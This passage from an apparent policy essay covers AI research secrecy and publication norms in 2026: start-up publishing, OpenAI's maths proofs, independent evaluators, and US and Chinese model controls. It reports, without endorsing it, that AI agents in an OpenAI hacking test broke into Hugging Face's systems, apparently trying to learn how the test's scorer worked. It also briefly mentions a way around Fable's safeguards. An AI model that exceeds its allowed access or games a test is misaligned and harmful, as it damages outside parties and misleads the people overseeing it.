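Start-ups publish even less. Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis (2026) counted papers from 317 AI companies worth at least $1 billion for *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint that referees have not yet reviewed. Its main results appear in Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. They counted papers on which a company had a leading role:

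- 166 of the companies (52.4%) had never published one.
- Sixteen companies had written about 60% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations.
- In 2025 the whole group led 950 AI papers, about 0.1% of the 919,486 published worldwide.

A company's valuation had almost no connection with how many papers it published (the correlation was 0.017). Investors evidently did not require papers.

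The other companies were not necessarily hiding discoveries. Many AI start-ups build products on other people's models and may have little research to report. The count also leaves out work by researchers who did not name their employer. It covers only start-ups, so it does not measure how much Google or Microsoft publishes.

### Do secretive companies still recruit?

People in AI used to say that good researchers would not join a company that kept them from publishing. Apple's change of policy in 2016 fits this claim. The company had long been secretive, and many observers thought it had been losing recruits to more open competitors. That December, its new head of AI research announced at NeurIPS that his staff could publish.

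The claim has become much weaker. According to Herald Business, only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers in the count. The company became the best-known employer in the field while publishing less about its main models.

Pay explains part of this. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. Even so, these sums are far larger than anything in Stern's study. Employees who hold shares also benefit financially from keeping the company's methods secret, which a citation would not do for them. Company researchers also have more computing power than a university could afford.

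Pay could replace papers partly because researchers had been using papers to prove their ability to employers, and there are now other ways to do this. The GPT-4 report listed staff by name under the parts of the project they had worked on, without describing the work. An engineer on that list can get another job without having published the method.

Pay matters less to researchers who publish because they want others to use their ideas. One former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a "career killer". Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its methods in detail, said in a 2024 interview that technical staff find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness helps attract them. Letting researchers publish may still help a company recruit when it cannot match the pay of its larger competitors.

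### One rule for academics and companies

If the field required authors of risky papers to wait six months before publishing, a doctoral student would risk losing priority just before looking for a job. A company would often lose nothing, because it had already planned to wait that long or never publish. It might even gain, since its competitors at universities would also publish later.

If authors also had to show the paper to an outside reviewer, the student would lose little, since they planned to publish it anyway. The company would have to trust a stranger with a very valuable method. A rule on withholding would therefore burden mainly academics, while outside review would be harder on companies.

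To follow a shared norm, academics would therefore need a dated record of their work, such as the hash that Partnership on AI suggested, and a promise from conferences not to reject a delayed paper as no longer new. Companies would need reviewers who could keep secrets. A funder could also compensate students for lost publications, as Szilard proposed for young physicists in 1940. None of these is technically difficult, but each needs someone to pay for it or run it.

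In the start-up study, 38% of the 1,988 company authors also held a post at a university or research institute. These researchers could face two sets of rules for one paper. If a norm covered only universities or only companies, they could easily avoid it by publishing through their other affiliation.

### OpenAI's mathematical proofs

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves competing to publish first. Both had begun to advertise their models with solutions to famous mathematical problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving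 fluids.

Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The allegation has made mathematicians more cautious. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, Buckmaster told Business Insider that some now fear they helped the model by using AI tools, and may talk less openly about their research. Fear of being scooped by a company's model could make academics more secretive too.

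On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Before the release, an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had asked companies to publish the prompts they gave their models and the models' reasoning. The group had also objected to companies testing private models on hard mathematical problems at all. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, it feared this would create a two-tier field in which the companies outran everyone else. OpenAI consulted the group about how to release the papers, but it did not name the model or publish the prompts, and it continued to test private models on such problems.

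OpenAI was more cautious with its next three results, which it announced on 26 October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study each result. The shepherds advised a different release for each one. OpenAI published the model's work on two of them, in geometry and computer science. In the third, it claimed to have shown that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it.

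The committee had Lean code to check as well as the written proof. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument, but people have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the company announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were doing this and would then release the code. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published it, but they withheld the written proof. They did not claim to understand that proof fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

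Critics objected quickly, and the advisory group called for the details immediately. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, reported in his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI to derive and publish similar documents. As with GPT-2, withholding one component achieved little once another was public.

On 25 November the committee released everything it had. Douglas and colleagues still defended the delay. They had found that the theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak, and that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. They compared a short hold to the few days that arXiv's moderators keep submissions. But they accepted that a group should not set the policy for its own delays. They wanted physicists to discuss the question, preferably through a professional society,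 and promised not to delay anything else until that had happened.

Their case for checking is reasonable. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had already found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The comparison with arXiv is weaker. As a comment on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* pointed out, arXiv does not advertise a paper while its moderators review it. OpenAI announced its proof 30 days before anyone outside the committee could read it. Woit thinks the announcement exaggerated the result, but during those weeks he could not examine the argument to show this.

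Academics normally have to show a proof to get credit for it. OpenAI got headlines before it let others read the proof, so it received much of the reward for being first without the disclosure usually required. It could have deposited a hash of the proof on 9 September, the day its model finished the written version, and announced the result when the committee had finished. That would have protected its priority just as well but brought less publicity.

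The dispute over the Yang–Mills proof was about accuracy and credit, since nobody involved feared that the proof was dangerous. It still shows what disapproval can and cannot achieve without a penalty. OpenAI changed its procedure several times in three months in response to complaints, but it did not accept the most demanding request, to stop testing private models on the field's hardest problems. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose roughly 750 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged other mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI but could not compel them to.

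### Who edits the evaluators' reports

Companies also try to control what outsiders publish about them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work in their offices to check how safe their models are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise.

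Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control. They worried that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a competitor. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

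When a contract lets a company review an evaluator's findings before publication, the company can sue if the evaluator breaks it. But the company's own reputation is at stake in the review. Its fear of leaks is genuine, but some trade secrets are also evidence of danger. If a company trained a model in a way that made it more likely to deceive people, the training method would be commercially valuable and would also be the first thing a regulator needed to know.

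The evaluators asked for firmer protection in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They wanted control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In the one-page White House accord of late September, company leaders accepted independent evaluation but did not settle how it should work.

One investigation had already tested these arrangements. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and two non-profit groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to find out why. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them more complete records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

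OpenAI then removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, though they said they had left out nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had taken into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators after the next serious incident.

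## Government controls on AI models in 2026

Two events in 2026 might count as the focusing event AI had lacked. METR and Redwood visited OpenAI after one of them. The other came in April, when Anthropic announced a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The United States and China both used legal powers over their companies' most capable models that year, but neither told researchers what to leave out of a paper.

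### What alarmed governments

Anthropic kept the model, Claude Mythos Preview, out of general release but let about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use it to look for flaws in their software. R&D World (2026) reported on the first month of testing. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Across all the partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws, and it could write working attacks without help. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, but Mozilla's fixes are strong evidence that the Firefox flaws were real.

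An attacker with the same model could have found the flaws first. Like Anthropic, OpenAI restricted access to some models before any government required it. It limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners and restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over biosecurity concerns.

The announcement only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and suggested future harm, but it had no victims, and the danger was spread across almost everyone who uses software.

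The July break-in fits better. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Anthropic's models also attacked outside websites, and describes alarm among researchers and government leaders over the summer's incidents.

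Neither event began with a published paper. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos when officials became worried about it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside a company. The break-in gave politicians little reason to propose a rule on publication, because such a rule would not have prevented it.

### The June executive order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

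Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme with AI companies. A company could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. The scheme gave the National Security Agency, which had once reviewed cryptographers' papers by agreement, a similar role in reviewing models.

Trump's order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers refused to join, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days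 was too short to find the risks.

Officials reportedly finished the scheme in early August, but the White House kept it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, noted that the government has long published technical limits in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its testing methods classified. AI companies had no public limit to check their models against. She also asked what would happen when the 30 days ran out and how a company could appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported on 13 October that the government had still not released the document.

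The secrecy also limited what the public could learn about finished models. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, his administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main model-testing office, to stop publishing its assessments.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June the government instead used a compulsory power, an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the publicly available Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

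According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without such a workaround. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for doing so. Anthropic was defending its own product and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger.

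The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported. Access to Fable began to return the next day. A week later, Mythos was still limited to some trusted American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*.

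OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely, but on 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. It is by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the unpublished scheme. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion about the executive order. Both are persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI. A company that expects the government to switch off its product if it declines a voluntary review faces something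 close to a penalty for declining. But only a few companies build models powerful enough to attract this attention, and they have no published rule to follow.

The directive worked quickly because it relied on existing export powers. Those powers exclude published information, so they would be hard to use against research papers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported was voluntary (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies accepted internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce those promises, and the accord sets no conditions for publishing research.

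The accord came after the summer's incidents and after Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to slow down, so the break-in may have helped bring it about. If so, this event, which best fits Birkland's definition, helped produce a weaker measure than the June directive, which the government issued a month before the break-in.

### China's draft and its registration rule

China's commerce ministry had also begun discussing controls before the break-in. The Straits Times article, a Reuters report from early July, describes a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including models not yet released. Two people familiar with the talks said officials feared that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China.

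Chinese legal experts had gone further at a roundtable in May, according to a summary in a Supreme People's Court journal. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers would not be allowed to release the most sensitive models publicly, or would have to keep them within China.

The ministry's draft catalogue, published on 16 October, was milder towards open release. It would exempt technology that is already public and make approval easier for other open-source exports. It proposed banning exports of six AI technologies and requiring licences for another 17, including the core technology of models that meet one of the three tests for size or ability.

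Until the final catalogue comes into force, the interim rule requires exporters to register a listed technology before they do any of the following:

- transfer its ownership abroad, for example by selling a patent
- license it for use abroad, for example by supplying model weights
- let a foreign owner take control of technology held in China
- anything else the ministry later adds.

ChinaTalk links the foreign-control provision to Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later reversed the deal. They had to use investment-review powers to do so, but under the finished catalogue they could require an export licence.

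Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who presented the revision as a routine update by a country that now exports technology as well as importing it. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thought it went beyond routine maintenance. The registration rule supports his view, since ChinaTalk found no precedent for one in any earlier revision. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to confuse compulsory registration with a licence. Companies must report what they are exporting, but registration does not require the ministry to approve each export.

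The consultation on the catalogue closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have adopted a final version in the weeks that followed. The Beijing law firm and Ding and Anderson still described it as a draft on 17 November, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December. The registration rule therefore probably still applied, while the bans and licences did not.

Some companies had already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may have encouraged this caution, but Alibaba could also earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away. Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws before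 releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft.

### Whether 2026 supplied a focusing event

| Measure | Date in 2026 | The July break-in | What it covers | Enforcer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Before | Models with advanced hacking ability | None for companies that stay out | Binding on officials, voluntary for companies |
| Export directive to Anthropic | 12 to 30 June | Before | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Commerce Department | Binding |
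| Unpublished review scheme | Early August | After, but ordered in June | Covered frontier models | None named publicly | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | 29 September | After | Safety controls at six companies | None | Voluntary |
| Chinese interim registration | From 16 October | After | Exports of 40 listed technologies, 23 of them AI | Commerce ministry | Binding |
| Chinese draft catalogue | Proposed 16 October | After, but under discussion before | The same 40 technologies | Commerce ministry, once final | None until final |

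Judging by the dates, Mythos was probably the more important trigger. R&D World credits the new models with shaping the June order, and Reuters' sources mention Mythos as a worry in Beijing. The break-in came too late to have caused the June measures or started the Chinese talks, though it may have made officials more determined to finish what they had begun.

Kingdon's account of policy windows also helps explain why officials chose to control models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let government testers see major models before release, so the June scheme extended an existing arrangement. The Commerce Department already had export powers, and China had kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. No government had a similar plan for AI papers. Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations might have supplied one, but nobody had turned them into a rule with an enforcer.

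The lack of a triggering event was an obstacle to controls on AI, and one alarming model was enough to overcome it. The lack of such an event is a weaker explanation for the absence of publication rules, because governments responded to that model without making any rules about papers. A disaster that investigators traced to a published method might still lead to such rules.

### What the controls do not cover

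A company that wants to release a model as capable as Mythos now has to consider the US and Chinese governments, while a university team that discovers a cheaper way to train one mostly does not. The American scheme assesses finished models by their hacking ability, and R&D World notes that cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones currently fall below its threshold. The Chinese draft does not restrict published papers.

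The controls are also national. The Commerce Department can restrict Anthropic and the Chinese ministry can restrict Alibaba, but neither can give orders to a volunteer group in Europe that uses no controlled technology. The two governments focus on different dangers. Hacking ability triggers the American review, while China's catalogue also covers size, rankings, sensitive training data and chip design. A developer could comply with both sets of controls and still publish a method for cloning voices.

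According to Akin, the Chinese list includes a proposed ban on exporting gain-of-function techniques for disease-causing microbes. This is the kind of work behind the bird flu dispute, in a field that already has rules on dangerous research. Although China's ministries could specify this hazard in a sentence, they would ban only the export of the technique, not research on it within China.

### Rivalry as a reason for secrecy

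In 2026, Trump's administration took two of America's best models off the market, and China proposed limits on its own companies. Neither government waited for the other to act first. This contradicts the broadest version of the common view that restraint is futile in a race between countries because whoever holds back will lose. The wartime physicists also found it easier to keep secrets once they had an enemy.

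Rivalry gives states a reason to hide whatever a rival would want to copy, which is a different aim from keeping a dangerous ability out of use. On 5 June, three days after signing the order on covered models, Trump issued a memorandum telling officials to make the most advanced models widely available to American national security staff. An agreement to restrain hacking models would also have to limit both countries' security agencies, and neither government offered such limits.

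Each government was also reluctant to let its companies lose foreign customers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign sales, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic the same day. Chinese companies attract users abroad partly by giving away their model weights, which probably explains why the draft makes open release easier than other exports.

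Rivalry between countries makes a field-wide agreement harder, though it can make national secrecy easier. A country that feared its rival might restrict papers, but it would choose them as much for their value to the rival as for their danger. It might also classify safety findings that the rest of the field needs.

### Reviewing research under an international halt

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, written in June by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes much stricter controls than any of these governments has adopted. It lists 28 ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to stop building AI that surpasses humans, including reviewing papers before publication. The agreement would make some research illegal, possibly punishable by prison. High-risk organisations would register their plans, let auditors into their offices and submit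 results before publishing them.

Scher worries that limits on computing power are not enough while researchers keep finding better methods. He cites a study of the methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use widely, or about 10²¹ operations. That is 100,000 times less than the common legal threshold of 10²⁶, and he knows of no reliable way to find every group with that much computing power.

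Scher's scheme is meant to catch such work later. Many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team needs a big cluster of chips to find out whether an idea works. Inspectors would search the code of training runs on those clusters for unfamiliar methods. Scher also thinks the number of people to monitor is manageable, probably tens of thousands. He guesses that a credible ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

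Scher acknowledges serious weaknesses. A government could build a secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem, and AI systems may soon do most of the research, leaving fewer people to interview or to report wrongdoing. Officials could also use the rules to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. He deliberately leaves open which research to ban, so inspectors would still need a definition of banned research, which the AI field lacks.

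Pre-publication review would also be limited under Scher's scheme because a team that knows it has broken the law will not send its paper to the authorities. The review would mostly catch researchers who had strayed into banned work by accident. Scher expects some rule-breakers to publish openly out of conviction, as the mathematicians in Chiodo and Clifton's anecdote said they would. Inspectors could then identify them, but the method would already be public.

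The proposal depends on governments first agreeing to the halt. It describes well what an enforcer would need, but a conference or funder that adopted only its publication review could not expect it to work. In the United States, compulsory review would also face the courts' presumption against prior restraint.

### Pachocki's limit on training

In November, OpenAI published a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits that AI developers would set jointly. They would agree on a measure of progress in training and promise not to pass a certain value until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

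A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50% and 25%. The loss for each is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, here 0.69 and 1.39. The average loss, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

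Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50% in the range where he expects new abilities.

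He wants developers to agree on how to test such models before anyone uses them. One condition for going further, for example, would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He is especially worried that AI systems will soon make rapid discoveries about training, perhaps in 2027.

Pachocki himself lists four problems with the measure. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not capture improvements made after the main training stage, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so a small gain near that limit might bring a large gain in ability.

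The most serious problem seems to be that perplexity can miss major improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in that time, largely because they learned to reason. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would not have stopped any of that progress. Mowshowitz also doubts that the lower score caused the sudden success in mathematics, since the models were improving in many ways at once. He still thinks the measure is useful and called on other companies to publish their scores.

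Comparing companies' models is difficult partly because the models may divide text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 400-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 100 nats. If one divides the text into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 1.00 and 0.80 per token. A limit of 0.90 would stop one company but not the other. Dividing by the length of the text instead gives both about 0.36 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this change when he announced a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. He could compare that score directly with those of OpenAI's models only because OpenAI had shared its test data and the two companies divide text in the same way.

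Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Microsoft followed, but Anthropic had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought American securities law might be the reason, because Anthropic was in the quiet period after its stock-market listing, which lasted until 14 December. Anthropic had also told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

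Pachocki does not say who would punish a company for passing the limit. A company could also make a model look less advanced by testing it on harder text, so an enforcer would need to choose the test data and keep it secret. The limit would apply to training, not publication, so a researcher who found a cheaper way to reach 0.70 could still post the method on arXiv, even if every company that signed had promised to stop at 0.71.
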